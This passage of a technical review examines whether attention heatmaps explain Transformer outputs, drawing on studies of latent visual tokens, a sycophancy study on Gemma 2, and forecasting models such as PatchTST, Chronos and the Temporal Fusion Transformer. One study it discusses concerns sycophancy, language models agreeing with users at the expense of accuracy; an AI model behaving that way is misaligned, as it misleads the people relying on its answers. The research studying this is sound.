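Changing only the attention pattern can change a model's answer. The models that Guo and colleagues studied often focused on a smaller part of the image while generating latent tokens than while answering. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly only with latent tokens. They then removed those tokens and redistributed the model's attention within the image as it answered, keeping the total attention on the image the same.

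The experiment compared three attention patterns: the one the model had used for its latent tokens, an equally concentrated pattern at random places, and attention to the correct part of the image. The table shows how many of the lost answers each pattern recovered. MVH and ILVR are two methods of training latent tokens.

| Model | Questions | Model's own pattern | Random places | Correct region |
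|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH, first training stage | 45 | 47% | 42% | 60% |
| MVH, second training stage | 18 | 39% | 33% | 56% |
| ILVR, first training stage | 78 | 36% | 33% | 49% |

The model's own attention pattern recovered only 3 to 6 percentage points more answers than attention to random places, and all three confidence intervals for the difference include zero. The samples are small, so the study can't rule out a moderate advantage, but it gives no good evidence that the particular places the model attended to were responsible for the recovered answers. Attention to the correct region recovered more answers in every case, which suggests that location can matter.

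The selection of questions also makes the recovery look larger. The model had got every question wrong without latent tokens, so any disturbance could only raise the score. Guessing among four options would recover about 25%, and the confidence interval for random places includes that figure for two of the three models.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They gave the model Gemma 2 descriptions of 948 social situations, with instructions to adopt one of three agreeable personas or a neutral one. Of the attention heads they examined, L26H12, in layer 26, redirected its attention most when the persona changed, but removing it barely affected the output. They conclude that the shift in attention was a consequence of information already present in the model's vectors, not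 a cause of its behaviour.

By contrast, another head, L30H7, was not unusual on any of the study's six measures of attention and head activity, and stood out only when the researchers removed heads. Someone using a heatmap to choose which heads to investigate would have picked L26H12 and missed L30H7.

These results don't contradict the experiment on images, because a single head can be unimportant in a model where attention as a whole matters. Guo and colleagues imposed a new pattern at selected layers, while the sycophancy study removed one of the 16 heads in a layer.

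An unchanged attention pattern can also be uninformative. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These averages don't explain why the outcomes differed, though averaging over heads and layers could hide differences in individual heads.

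### How interventions can mislead

A model may have a backup for the part a researcher removes. Suppose two heads both pass on Monday's peak demand, and a later layer uses whichever value is larger. Removing either head alone leaves the forecast unchanged, but removing both loses the information. A researcher who tests one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Kadem and Zheng point out that a component's importance can therefore depend on which other components are present.

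Removing heads together can expose this problem. The sycophancy study measured how much each removal changed the model's next-word probabilities, using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. For one persona, removing heads L22H9 and L22H3 together gave a divergence of 0.032, while their separate effects added up to 0.018. Jain and colleagues attribute the difference to cooperation between the heads, but two heads that back each other up would produce the same pattern.

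Heads L22H10 and L22H11 had a joint effect of 0.004, while their separate effects added up to 0.019. Jain and colleagues call these heads backups for each other. That interpretation is doubtful, because removing a component and its backup together should do more damage than the separate tests suggest. The results fit better with two heads whose outputs partly cancel.

Interventions can also create vectors unlike any that occurred during training. The output may then change because later layers handle an unfamiliar vector badly, not because the model needed the missing information. In one version of the image models, setting the vectors for the markers around the latent tokens to zero reduced accuracy by 0.585. In nearly all runs on one benchmark, the model produced latent tokens without stopping. This shows that the model fails without its usual markers, but the size of the drop in accuracy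 doesn't measure how much information they contain.

Patching reduces this risk because the replacement comes from a real run, but it doesn't remove the risk. A vector that is normal in a run from a week in January may still form an unfamiliar combination with vectors from a week in July.

The choice of replacement also changes what the test measures. Suppose a head always adds between 99 and 101 megawatts to a forecast. Setting its output to zero changes the forecast by about 100 megawatts, while replacing it with its average of 100 changes the forecast by at most 1. The first test shows that the model needs the head's usual output, and the second shows that variation in that output between inputs hardly matters.

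For individual heads, Jain and colleagues report the effect of setting the output to zero divided by the effect of replacing it with an average. This ratio was 8 to 11 for L22H10, depending on the persona, and 0.30 to 0.36 for L22H1, where the average was more disruptive than zero. A high ratio suggests that the average is a fairly good substitute for the head's output, because it does much less damage than zero. The researchers instead interpret a high ratio as a sign that an average can't substitute for the head.

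The effect measured by input masking depends on the value that replaces the original. If a load forecaster reads temperature in degrees Celsius, replacing a value with zero represents a freezing day and may increase the predicted demand for heating. Replacing a January temperature with the yearly average represents an unusually mild day. A real temperature from another January day would test a smaller and more typical change. A reported effect is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state which replacement they used.

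## Interventions on attention in forecasting models

Most of the experiments in the previous section used models that process language, but Liang and colleagues tested forecasting models. They replaced the attention weights in PatchTST, iTransformer and several other models, then measured the effect on accuracy.

### Replacing the attention matrix

The experiment used four substitutes for the matrix of attention weights.

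| Replacement | Weight on each token | What the attention block still does |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | Nothing, so each token continues through the residual connection and the feed-forward block |
| Identity | 1 on itself, 0 on the others | Transforms each token separately |
| Average | 1/n on each of n tokens | Mixes all tokens equally |
| Fixed learned matrix | Learned in training, the same for every input | Mixes tokens in unequal shares that ignore the input |

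Comparing the identity matrix with the average shows whether tokens need to exchange information inside the attention block. Comparing the average with the original attention shows whether it matters which tokens get more weight. The second comparison is the relevant one for a heatmap, which shows only how the weights differ.

The table gives mean squared errors for PatchTST and for Timer, a forecaster pretrained on many different series. ETTh1 and ETTm2 contain readings from electricity transformers.

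| Model, data and horizon | Original | Identity | Zeros | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, ETTh1, 96 steps | 0.404 | 0.381 | 0.384 | 0.392 |
| PatchTST, ETTh1, 720 steps | 0.559 | 0.459 | 0.467 | 0.521 |
| PatchTST, ETTm2, 96 steps | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| PatchTST, weather, 96 steps | 0.162 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.154 |
| Timer, electricity use | 0.133 | 0.155 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
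| Timer, road traffic | 0.350 | 0.397 | 0.394 | 0.358 |

On ETTh1 at 96 steps, PatchTST was least accurate with its original attention. The standard deviation between random seeds was 0.003 or less, too small to explain the gap. At 720 steps the gap is wider but less certain, because the original model's error had a standard deviation of 0.069. Across five datasets and four horizons, replacing the original attention with the identity matrix never raised PatchTST's average error.

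PatchTST can work without attention because its final linear layer still combines the patches. The original attention may have made some forecasts worse by making it easier for the model to fit noise in the training data, though this experiment doesn't test that explanation.

Electricity use and road traffic were exceptions. Replacing the attention weights with zeros slightly reduced accuracy on these two datasets, while replacing them with the average or the fixed learned matrix kept it stable. The difference was clearest in Timer, where mixing tokens mattered but the particular weights added little. On the electricity data, the identity matrix, which stops tokens from exchanging information, raised Timer's error from 0.133 to 0.155. The average, which mixes tokens equally, raised it only to 0.135. Equal mixing therefore avoided about 90% of the increase in error on the electricity data,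 and about 83% on the traffic data.

The evidence from other models is less consistent than Liang and colleagues claim. Lag-Llama, another pretrained forecaster, had an error of 0.015 on exchange rates with its original attention, 0.019 with the average and 0.115 with the identity matrix. On a series of airline passengers, using the average reduced its error from 0.118 to 0.069. These results don't include the variation between runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The appendix tables for iTransformer repeat the PatchTST results exactly, including the standard deviations. This looks like a copying error, so those tables can't count as separate evidence.

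### Changing a model after training

Liang and colleagues report variation between training seeds for PatchTST, which implies that they trained each version with its attention already replaced. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's training with uniform weights, this tests whether the task requires learned attention, but not whether a model already trained with attention depends on it.

To test a finished model, Liang and colleagues disturbed its attention in two ways:

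new weights = (1 − α) × softmax(scores + noise) + α/n

Raising α moves the weights towards an even spread. With α at 0.5, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three days become 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22. With α at 1, all three become 0.33. The noise changes the scores before the softmax. Its size is set relative to the variation in the scores, so enough noise makes the pattern random.

Neither change noticeably affected the model's average error, even at full strength. Similar disturbances to the feed-forward blocks raised the error substantially. Liang and colleagues plot these results as surfaces, without giving numerical values, and conclude that the model's accuracy depends mostly on the feed-forward blocks.

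The experiment shows only that the trained model's average accuracy barely depends on its attention pattern. The attention block may still matter, because at α = 1 it still adds an average of the value vectors to every token. The comparison with the feed-forward blocks is also hard to interpret, since the two disturbances have no common unit. And an unchanged average error doesn't rule out large changes in a few unusual forecasts, which may be the ones shown in a published heatmap.

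The null result is worth taking seriously partly because a similar test did find an effect in a different model. Liang and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer, an image classifier whose architecture is close to PatchTST's, and then made its attention uniform. Accuracy fell from 89.8% to 33.4% when they changed all eight layers, to 82.1% when they changed only the first four, and to 44.2% when they changed only the last four. Uniform attention can therefore greatly reduce the accuracy of a trained model that relies on unequal weights.

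Removing positional encodings, the numbers a Transformer uses to represent each token's position in the sequence, produced a similar contrast. Setting them to zero after training reduced the image classifier's accuracy to 32.4%, while PatchTST's error stayed at 0.142. PatchTST's final linear layer has separate coefficients for each patch position, so patch order still affects its output.

### A series with known events

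With real data, nobody knows which past hours a forecaster ought to attend to, so Liang and colleagues made an artificial series in which the relevant past steps are known. The series combines a sine wave, a little noise and a triangular pulse every 80 steps. Each pulse lasts 10 steps, and its height depends on a state that can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The current state determines the possible next states, with some transitions certain and others random. To predict the next pulse, a model has to identify the most recent one and apply the transition rule.

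They trained PatchTST on this series with 336 past steps as input, divided into 21 patches of 16 steps. Four or five of those patches contained information about a pulse. To see which patches the model used to predict the next pulse, they added tokens for the future steps and plotted the attention from the token where that pulse would occur.

In the paper's example, the patches with pulses received surprisingly little attention, and the most recent of them received almost none. The model then predicted the wrong height. Across many samples, attention weights had nearly identical distributions for patches with and without pulses. The model sometimes misjudged state 2, even though the rule made that state certain, and did worse on state 3.

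The single example is a harder case than it appears because its most recent informative patch was in state 0. The description suggests that a pulse's height is its state multiplied by 0.5. If so, that patch had no pulse, only the sine wave and noise, and the model had to detect that a pulse was missing. The distributions across many samples are better evidence because they include every state.

The map in this experiment comes from a model with one attention head. Liang and colleagues used one head because maps from many heads were difficult to interpret, and they report that a 16-head version performed about as well. In models with several heads, most heads had close to uniform attention weights.

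Low attention and poor forecasts occurred together here, but the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. The patch vectors may not have represented the pulse's height in a form that attention could use. If so, forcing more weight onto the right patch might not have helped. Liang and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They point out that PatchTST expands 16 readings into a vector of 128 numbers with a single linear layer, and that freezing this layer at its random starting values barely changed accuracy. But when they tried more complex ways of producing the vectors, uniform attention still did about as well as learned attention, so the linear layer can't be the whole cause.

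### Removing heads from pretrained forecasters

Larger models pretrained on many series depend on some of their attention heads but do not need a sizeable minority of them. Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, studied five such models, which can forecast a new series without further training. They set the outputs of chosen heads to zero and tested the models on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with about 144,000 series from seven domains. In some tests they also removed feed-forward blocks.

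| Model | Heads removed | Feed-forward blocks removed | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toto | 29% | 0 | 3.5% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 28% | 6 | 4.2% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 28% | 2 | 6.1% |
| Toto | 43% | 0 | 10.1% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 42% | 6 | 10.7% |

The error here is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a model's error by that of a simple reference forecast so that series with different units can be compared. The averages hide some variation, as Toto became more accurate on 30 of the benchmark's 97 test sets after the removals in the first row.

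The choice of heads was important. Bao and colleagues ranked the heads in each layer by the stable rank of the matrix that combines a head's query and key projections:

stable rank = sum of squared singular values / largest squared singular value

Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in different directions. Values of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates, while values of 2, 2 and 2 give a stable rank of 3. Bao and colleagues suggest that heads with a low stable rank can specialise in a few kinds of match, while those with a high one may spread their attention more widely. In several of the most expendable layers, removing the heads with the highest stable rank first did the least damage, but this did not hold consistently across layers.

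When the researchers removed the same number of heads from the same layers of TimesFM at random, some forecasts lost their structure completely. So these results don't mean that any 28% of heads can be removed safely. The reported losses may also be slightly too low, because the researchers used GIFT-Eval both to decide how many heads each layer needed and to measure the final error.

Most of the redundancy was in the middle layers. Removing all the heads in layer 10 of TimesFM, which has 20 layers numbered from 0, left the error nearly unchanged on almost every test set. Removing all the heads in layer 0 raised the error by at least 25% on almost every test set. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the output of the heads in its first layer, but this test doesn't show how much their attention patterns matter, because setting a head to zero removes its values as well as its weights.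 Giving those heads uniform weights would test the patterns more directly.

### Heads that copy the past

In Chronos, an older relative of Chronos-Bolt, Bao and colleagues found a clearer connection between an attention pattern and a forecast. Each Chronos token is one time step, and the part of the model that produces the forecast attends to the part that processes the past. Some heads have low entropy, meaning they concentrate their weight on a few steps. For some series, their heatmaps show a diagonal band, because the attended step moves forward by one each time the forecast does. With a daily cycle, such a head might attend to yesterday's 9:00 reading when forecasting 9:00 today, then to yesterday's 10:00 when forecasting 10:00.

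This pattern is a plausible mechanism for what Bao and colleagues call context parroting, in which a forecaster repeats an earlier stretch of the series almost exactly. When they tested this by removing attention heads from Chronos, the model still copied without its most diffuse heads, but removing a single low-entropy head made copying break down in examples from a monthly series and a simulated chaotic system.

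The effect varied between series. For one set of daily solar data, Chronos predicted a nearly constant average, and removing a low-entropy head didn't change this. The evidence consists of example forecasts, so it doesn't show how often one head is essential. Still, it is stronger evidence than a heatmap alone, because changing the suspected mechanism stopped the copying.

### Why one averaged map can mislead

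These results show another problem with maps averaged over heads. Such maps count every head equally, even though some heads can be removed with almost no effect on the forecast and others can't.

Suppose a layer has 12 heads, each attending to 512 past steps. One head copies from last Monday and gives the matching hour a weight of 0.80, while the other 11 spread their attention evenly. The averaged map shows a weight of about 0.07 on that hour, the same as if all 12 heads had given it 0.07. Removing one head could end the copying in the first case, but in the second the other 11 heads would still carry the information.

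An averaged map can also highlight the wrong hour. If three of the diffuse heads each gave the latest hour a weight of 0.30, that hour's average weight would be about 0.08. It would then be brighter than the hour being copied, even if removing those three heads had no effect on the forecast.

Averaging over forecast steps further obscures a diagonal band. If a head gives a weight of 0.80 to a different past hour for each of 24 future hours, averaging those 24 rows leaves about 0.03 on each attended hour. The averaged map would show moderate weight across the whole previous day and hide the hour-by-hour match that makes copying possible.

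Mapping each head separately avoids these problems. But a sharp map is still only a reason to test a head, because a head that attends mostly to a sink also has low entropy.

### Masking weeks in an influenza forecast

Another way to test attention is to remove the inputs that receive the most of it. Hashemi, Hooshmand and Razzaghi (2026), in *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other*, did this with a model that forecasts influenza-like illness in the United States. The model reads 36 weeks of surveillance figures and a short text for each week, then predicts the next 12 weeks. It has two attention calculations between the numbers and the text, one in each direction.

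For each test forecast, the researchers masked the weeks with the most attention, the weeks with the least, or the same number chosen at random, and measured the increase in mean squared error. The table shows the results for three masked weeks, using the paper's names for the two directions.

| Direction | Most attended | Random | Least attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text→Numerical | 1.444 | 0.167 | 0.003 |
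| Numerical→Text | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

In both directions, masking the most attended weeks did the most harm and masking the least attended weeks did the least. This order held for every number of masked weeks from 1 to 12, and the differences grew as more weeks were masked. The effect was large in the Text→Numerical direction, where an increase of 1.44 would more than double the model's average error of 1.12 across ten training runs.

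The size of the effect varied a lot between forecasts. Hashemi and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 0.41 for Text→Numerical and 0.24 for Numerical→Text. They define d as the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, so even in the stronger direction the average was less than half the standard deviation. A high weight was informative on average, but that doesn't make it a reliable guide to any one forecast.

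The main difficulty is that the most attended weeks in the Text→Numerical direction were overwhelmingly the most recent. Recent weeks are useful to almost any forecaster, so masking them would probably make forecasts worse even if the attention weights had no effect on the forecast. Hashemi and colleagues call this a recency confound and say that separating the effects of recency and attention would require varying them independently. One such test would compare weeks of the same age that receive high attention in some forecasts and low attention in others.

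It is also unclear whether the large effect came from masking numbers or text, because the paper uses the label "Text→Numerical" for attention from numbers to text in one place and from text to numbers in another. If the masked weeks contained surveillance figures, the recency explanation would be especially strong, since the latest case numbers are an obvious basis for predicting the next ones. The result would be more surprising if those weeks contained text.

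Some of the added error may also come from the gap itself, because the model didn't train on histories with whole weeks missing. Removing random or least attended weeks partly controls for this, but a gap in the most recent weeks could be more disruptive than one six months earlier.

For these reasons, Hashemi and colleagues call the attention "functionally informative" and decline to call the result causal. That is a reasonable description. Masking a week changes the model's input, and the change in error is a real effect of the masking, but this does not prove that the week mattered because of its attention weight.

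The same study also tested versions of the model trained with only one direction of attention. Removing the Text→Numerical direction before training raised the error from 1.04 to 1.15, a much smaller increase than masking three of its most attended weeks caused in the finished model. Each version was trained only once, and the difference is close to the normal variation between runs. Losing information can therefore badly disrupt a finished model, even if the model would have learned to manage without that information during training.

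### Designs in which attention improves accuracy

Attention can still be useful for forecasting. *MORPHEUS-2.0* (Aakriti, Cherukumalli and colleagues, 2026) reports a pretrained forecaster in which the design of attention substantially affects accuracy. The model's tokens form a grid, with variables such as load and temperature on one axis and time patches on the other.

The researchers compared three ways for tokens to attend to one another. Full attention lets a token attend to every available position on the grid. Dual-axis attention runs two separate calculations, one over other variables at the same time and one over other times for the same variable. A gate then combines the results:

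output = (1 − g) × result across variables + g × result across time

One version fixes g at 0.5, and the other lets each layer learn its own value. The table gives MASE on GIFT-Eval relative to a forecast that repeats the last seasonal cycle, which would score 1.

| Attention design | All test sets | Test sets with several variables |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 0.759 | 0.774 |
| Dual-axis, fixed gate | 0.725 | 0.748 |
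| Dual-axis, learned gate | 0.685 | 0.703 |

Dual-axis attention with a fixed gate reduced the overall error by 4.5%, and learning the gate reduced it by a further 5.5%. The models had the same number of layers and training settings, so the attention design most likely explains the improvement. Aakriti and colleagues suggest that full attention could represent the same relationships but has to learn them from the data, which it does less well with the same amount of training.

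This is good evidence that attention can affect a forecasting model's accuracy, but it doesn't conflict with the results from PatchTST, because all three versions use learned attention and none replaces it with an even average. The experiment shows that accuracy depends on which tokens can attend to one another and how the model combines the results. It doesn't test whether the weights within each row matter, or whether a bright cell on a heatmap identifies an important input.

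The learned gate accounts for most of the improvement, but it consists of only nine numbers, one per layer, which stay the same for every input. Ordinary heatmaps of the two attention calculations would not show these numbers. If the gate value g were 0.9 in a layer, attention across time would have nine times the coefficient of attention across variables, yet both heatmaps could have equally bright cells.

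The later layers of the influenza model block attention from earlier weeks to later ones. When Hashemi and colleagues removed this restriction and retrained the model, the error rose from about 1.09 to 1.71. This again shows that the choice of permitted connections affects accuracy, but it does not test the weights the model assigns within them.

### When a heatmap is likely to matter to the forecast

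In PatchTST, past data can reach the forecast without passing through attention. In Morpheus-2.0, each future value starts as an empty placeholder, and inside the model only attention can bring past data into it. The same is true of CATS, the forecaster that Kim and Kim compared with PatchTST. This difference in architecture can greatly change the result of an intervention. Training Morpheus-2.0 without positional encodings increased its error by 85%, while removing them from an already trained PatchTST made no difference.

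Even when past values can reach the forecast only through attention, a uniform average may work nearly as well as the learned weights. This is likely when the past values are similar, or when the model mainly needs their general level. It is much less likely when the forecast depends on one particular stretch of the past, as in the copying that Bao and colleagues observed, because a uniform average over a week can't reproduce the shape of last Monday.

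An attention pattern that changes with the input is also more relevant to an individual forecast than one that stays the same. If every input window produces the same bright column in the heatmap, a fixed matrix could supply those weights. The column might still affect the output, but it wouldn't explain why today's forecast differs from yesterday's.

To check a heatmap, an analyst can replace the displayed weights in the finished model with equal weights and compare the two forecasts hour by hour. If a predicted peak of 812 megawatts becomes 811, the uneven weighting had little effect on that peak. If it becomes 760, the weighting mattered, and masking individual hours can help identify which ones were responsible.

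## What attention maps can diagnose in a forecasting model

An analyst can learn something about a forecasting model from its attention weights, even without an intervention. Lim and colleagues designed the Temporal Fusion Transformer so that people could read its weights, and later studies of electricity load have adopted its plots. Some of those plots only show how the model distributes attention, while others come with claims about what drives the forecast.

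### How the Temporal Fusion Transformer produces its weights

The model's variable selection network first gives each input a weight at each time step. These weights sum to one across the inputs. The model multiplies a processed version of each input by its weight and adds the results to get one vector per time step. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, then reads these vectors in order, and an attention layer averages the LSTM's outputs over time.

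Lim and colleagues gave all heads the same values, so a map averaged over heads shows exactly the weights that this layer applies to those values. Suppose two days have values of 12 and 10. One head gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, for an output of 11.8, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, for 10.2. The average output is 11, which is also what the averaged weights of 0.5 and 0.5 produce.

The columns of the map are still hard to interpret. The LSTM adds information from earlier hours to each vector, so the column for 9:00 on Monday may reflect information from Sunday night. A gated connection can also carry the LSTM's output around the attention layer, and the forecast may depend mostly on that route.

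### Seasonal patterns and input weights

Lim and colleagues used attention to look for repeating patterns in traffic on 440 freeways around San Francisco. The model read a week of hourly data and predicted the next day. Across the test set, the attention weights peaked at 24-hour intervals, at the same hour of previous days.

They infer that the model has learned a strong daily pattern. This reasonably describes the model's routing and doesn't depend on a hand-picked example. They also say the method measures "the contributions of features at fixed lags", which is a stronger claim than the weights support. Traffic at 9:00 is often similar from one weekday to the next, so moving attention between those days might barely change the forecast.

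Like attention weights, variable selection weights multiply vectors of different lengths and directions, so they don't measure influence. In a model of grocery sales, past sales had a median weight of 0.324 among 11 past inputs, or 3.6 times an even share. Among eight future inputs, national holidays had a median weight of 0.220 and promotions had 0.170, or 1.8 and 1.4 times an even share. These weights alone don't establish the caption's claim that promotions and national holidays "have the greatest influence on sales forecasts".

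The past and future weights also come from separate softmax calculations, so they can't show whether past sales matter more than future holidays. The table highlights weights above 0.1, including the day of the month among the future inputs, but its median weight of 0.116 is less than an even share of 0.125.

### Detecting a change of regime

Attention can also change when the data enter an unusual period. To detect this, Lim and colleagues measure the distance between the attention pattern p at one time and the average pattern q:

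distance = √(1 − sum of √(p(j) × q(j)))

The distance is 0 when the patterns are identical and 1 when they have no keys in common. For the four-day panels A and B used earlier, the square roots are about 0.370, 0.293, 0.202 and 0.047. They add up to 0.912, so the distance is √0.088, or 0.30.

For each forecast date, they averaged this distance over all the forecast steps. They applied the measure to a model that predicts the volatility of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and marked periods with a distance above 0.3 as significant. The model spread its attention evenly when volatility was low, but shifted it towards sharp changes in trend when volatility was high, including around the 2008 financial crisis.

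This shows that the model's internal state changed during volatile periods, but not that the change in attention improved the forecasts or that the distance gave a warning that volatility itself did not. The example also comes from the training period, so it can't show how well the threshold works on new data.

Nicola and colleagues, at the Politecnico di Torino, used the same model and distance for the university building in Palermo. They write in their abstract that the attention analysis "highlights the most critical timesteps for generating forecasts". "Critical" suggests that the forecast would be less accurate without those hours, but an attention pattern alone can't show that. Testing that would require a masking experiment like the one on the influenza forecasts, with a control for how recent the hours are.

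The model's average percentage error was 7.40%, compared with 9.87% for an LSTM without attention. Attention may not explain the gap, because the LSTM did not receive calendar information for the hours it was predicting. Nicola and colleagues also found that the model's built-in input weights can conflict with permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when someone shuffles an input's values.

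### An attention peak that misses the demand peak

Akamatsu and Yamanaka tested whether the hour with the most weight in an attention map explains when the model predicts peak demand. Their model forecasts electricity demand in Panama. An image Transformer summarises a picture of the past week's demand as a single query, which attends to the weather and calendar data for the next 24 hours.

The test covered 31 daily forecasts in January 2019. For each day, the researchers compared the hour when demand peaked with the hour of the predicted peak and the hour with the most attention. They also included a reference forecast that repeats demand from the same hour a week earlier.

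| Source of the peak hour | Median error | Exact matches | Lift within one hour of this peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed demand | – | – | 1.16 |
| Model's forecast | 0 hours | 51.6% | 1.11 |
| Same hour last week | 0 hours | 51.6% | 1.14 |
| Highest attention | 5 hours | 0% | – |

On 27 days, the predicted peak was closer to the observed peak than the attention peak was. The attention peak was closer on two days, and they tied on the other two.

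The absence of exact matches is only mildly surprising, because an hour chosen at random each day would match 1.3 times in 31 days on average, and about 27% of such periods would have no matches. The median error is more informative. If demand peaks in the early afternoon, a random hour has a median error of about 6 hours, so the attention peak was hardly better than a guess.

The hour with the most attention can be unstable when attention is spread widely, so the researchers also measured lift, which is attention relative to an even spread. Lift was only slightly above 1 around all three demand peaks. Attention was therefore no more concentrated around the model's predicted peak than around last week's peak.

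The model's design makes this less surprising. All 24 predictions come from one summary vector, which passes through more layers after the attention step, so the weight on 15:00 isn't specific to the 15:00 forecast. The model can also infer the usual peak hour from past demand, as the success of last week's values suggests.

Akamatsu and Yamanaka repeated the experiment with three random seeds, using the 30 days available for all three.

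| Seed | Median error, attention peak | Exact matches, attention peak | Exact matches, forecast | Days attention was closer | Days forecast was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 hours | 0% | 53.3% | 2 | 26 |
| 1 | 6.0 hours | 10.0% | 53.3% | 2 | 25 |
| 2 | 1.0 hour | 16.7% | 66.7% | 2 | 22 |

The median error of the forecast peak was 0 hours with every seed. The forecast located the demand peak better than attention did in all three runs, but the gap varied a lot. With seed 2, the attention peak was usually within about an hour of the demand peak. A fixed daily pattern could also land near the peak on most days without responding to it, so someone who had trained only that version could have concluded too readily that attention identifies the peak. To rule out a fixed pattern, an analyst would need to check whether the attention peak moves when the demand peak does.

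The sample is small, and consecutive forecasts share 144 of their 168 hours of history, so the days aren't independent. The results also come from one month, one dataset and one unusual architecture. Akamatsu and Yamanaka conclude that such a mismatch can occur but don't claim that it is common. They suggest that attention may help the model take in future weather, but say their experiments don't establish this causal role.

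### Four properties that a heatmap can run together

The Panama study separates four properties of an attention pattern.

| Property | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Average correlation between each day's profile and the mean profile | 0.83 |
| Input sensitivity | Change in the profile after setting future weather to its training average | Nearly uniform, with lift around the observed peak falling from 1.16 to 1.00 |
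| Diagnostic utility | Rank correlation between the forecast–attention gap and the forecast's peak error | 0.08 |
| Explanatory validity | Agreement between the attention peak and the demand peaks | Weak |

The attention profile may follow the daily weather cycle, which would explain the first two results. Weather usually follows a similar pattern each day, so the profile would be consistent, and removing that pattern would flatten it. This explanation is plausible but untested, and replacing the weather with averages also gives the model unusual inputs.

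Akamatsu and Yamanaka tested whether a large gap between the predicted peak and the attention peak is a sign that the forecast is wrong. It was not in their sample, but with only 31 days, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.4. The forecast also had no timing error on about half the days, which left little variation to explain. Attention might still help identify other kinds of failure.

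A pattern can therefore be stable and respond to the input without explaining the output. Heatmaps make stability and response to the input easy to see, and a clear, repeating pattern can make it seem that the other two properties have also passed a test.

### Comparing attention with known answers

With artificial data, researchers can choose which past steps determine the target and then check whether attention is concentrated on those steps. Delibasoglu and Heintz (2025) created eight such datasets for *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention*. In one, the target depended on values 1 to 15 steps earlier, and in another on values 71 to 77 steps earlier.

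The paper that introduced CrossScaleNet compares the model's attention maps by eye with those of three other forecasters. PatchTST roughly identified the important periods. The Temporal Fusion Transformer struggled with two of the datasets but did relatively better on the others. CrossScaleNet came closest to identifying the important time steps, although it did not always find the exact ones. The paper reports that iTransformer failed, which is unsurprising because its attention has no time axis.

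When an attention map doesn't match the known steps, the map may misrepresent what the model uses, or the model may not have learned to use the right steps. The Temporal Fusion Transformer's forecasts were relatively inaccurate on these datasets, so its attention might correctly reflect the wrong pattern the model had learned.

A more accurate model doesn't necessarily produce a better attention map. Delibasoglu and Heintz tested two versions of CrossScaleNet and preferred the maps from the version with separate keys for attention between and within patches. On the dataset where steps 71 to 77 are important, that version had a higher mean squared error than the version with shared keys (0.274 compared with 0.257).

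One test on real data masked the time steps with the most attention and scored how much this affected each model. For air pollution in Beijing, masking the top 10% gave scores of 0.373 for CrossScaleNet, 0.139 for PatchTST and 0.076 for iTransformer. Masking the top 50% gave 0.519 for PatchTST but only 0.432 for CrossScaleNet. These scores depend both on how much missing data harms each model's forecasts and on the quality of its attention map. Random masking within each model, as in the influenza study, would help separate the two.

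### Comparing attention with Shapley values

Shapley values are another way to measure an input's importance. They come from game theory, where they divide the result of a cooperative game among its players. For a forecast, the calculation adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. The resulting values add up to the difference between the full prediction and the prediction with no inputs.

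Most forecasting models can't run with inputs missing, so standard methods fill the gaps with values from other examples. This can create impossible data, such as midnight on Monday followed by noon on Friday, or 30°C in winter. SHAPformer, developed by Hertel and colleagues, avoids this problem by masking the missing inputs in its attention calculations. During training, the model randomly hides each group of inputs half the time, so it learns to forecast without them.

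SHAPformer treats each of the past seven days and each covariate as a separate group. The 13 groups have 2¹³, or 8,192, possible subsets, few enough for the model to evaluate them all.

Hertel and colleagues tested several methods for estimating the importance of inputs on artificial data that resembled electricity load. They knew how the data depended on past load, the calendar and other inputs, and they added two inputs of pure noise. The table shows each method's average error on this data and how much its importance values varied over five training runs on real German load data. KernelSHAP, PermutationSHAP and WindowSHAP estimate Shapley values, and the researchers applied them to a standard Transformer.

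| Method | Error on artificial data (percentage points) | Variation between runs on load data (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 8.04 | 5.57 |
| KernelSHAP | 11.09 | 0.50 |
| PermutationSHAP | 7.98 | 0.75 |
| WindowSHAP | 5.41 | 0.40 |
| SHAPformer | 1.64 | 1.60 |

The figures for the Temporal Fusion Transformer come from its variable selection weights, not from its attention over time. The model forecast the artificial data about as accurately as SHAPformer, so poor forecasting probably doesn't explain its larger error. It also gave some importance to the noise inputs, which is partly unavoidable because a softmax never gives an available input a weight of exactly zero.

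The comparison gives Shapley methods an advantage, because the researchers defined the correct answers by calculating Shapley values for the process that generated the data. Even so, KernelSHAP had a larger error than the Temporal Fusion Transformer. An explanation based on Shapley values can still be inaccurate, because its accuracy also depends on how the method handles missing inputs.

### Correlated inputs and neighbouring hours

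Shapley values, like attention weights, describe a model and not the causes of electricity demand. Temperature can have a small Shapley value even where heat drives demand, if the hour and month already predict much of the rise.

On German load data, for example, Hertel and colleagues found that SHAPformer relied most on past load. For a standard Transformer, PermutationSHAP and WindowSHAP gave more importance to the hour and day of the week, and much less to past load. The two models had almost the same error, at 266 and 263 megawatts. Past load and the calendar both indicate the usual demand at a given hour, so a model can rely on either. Some of the difference in importance may also come from the explanation methods.

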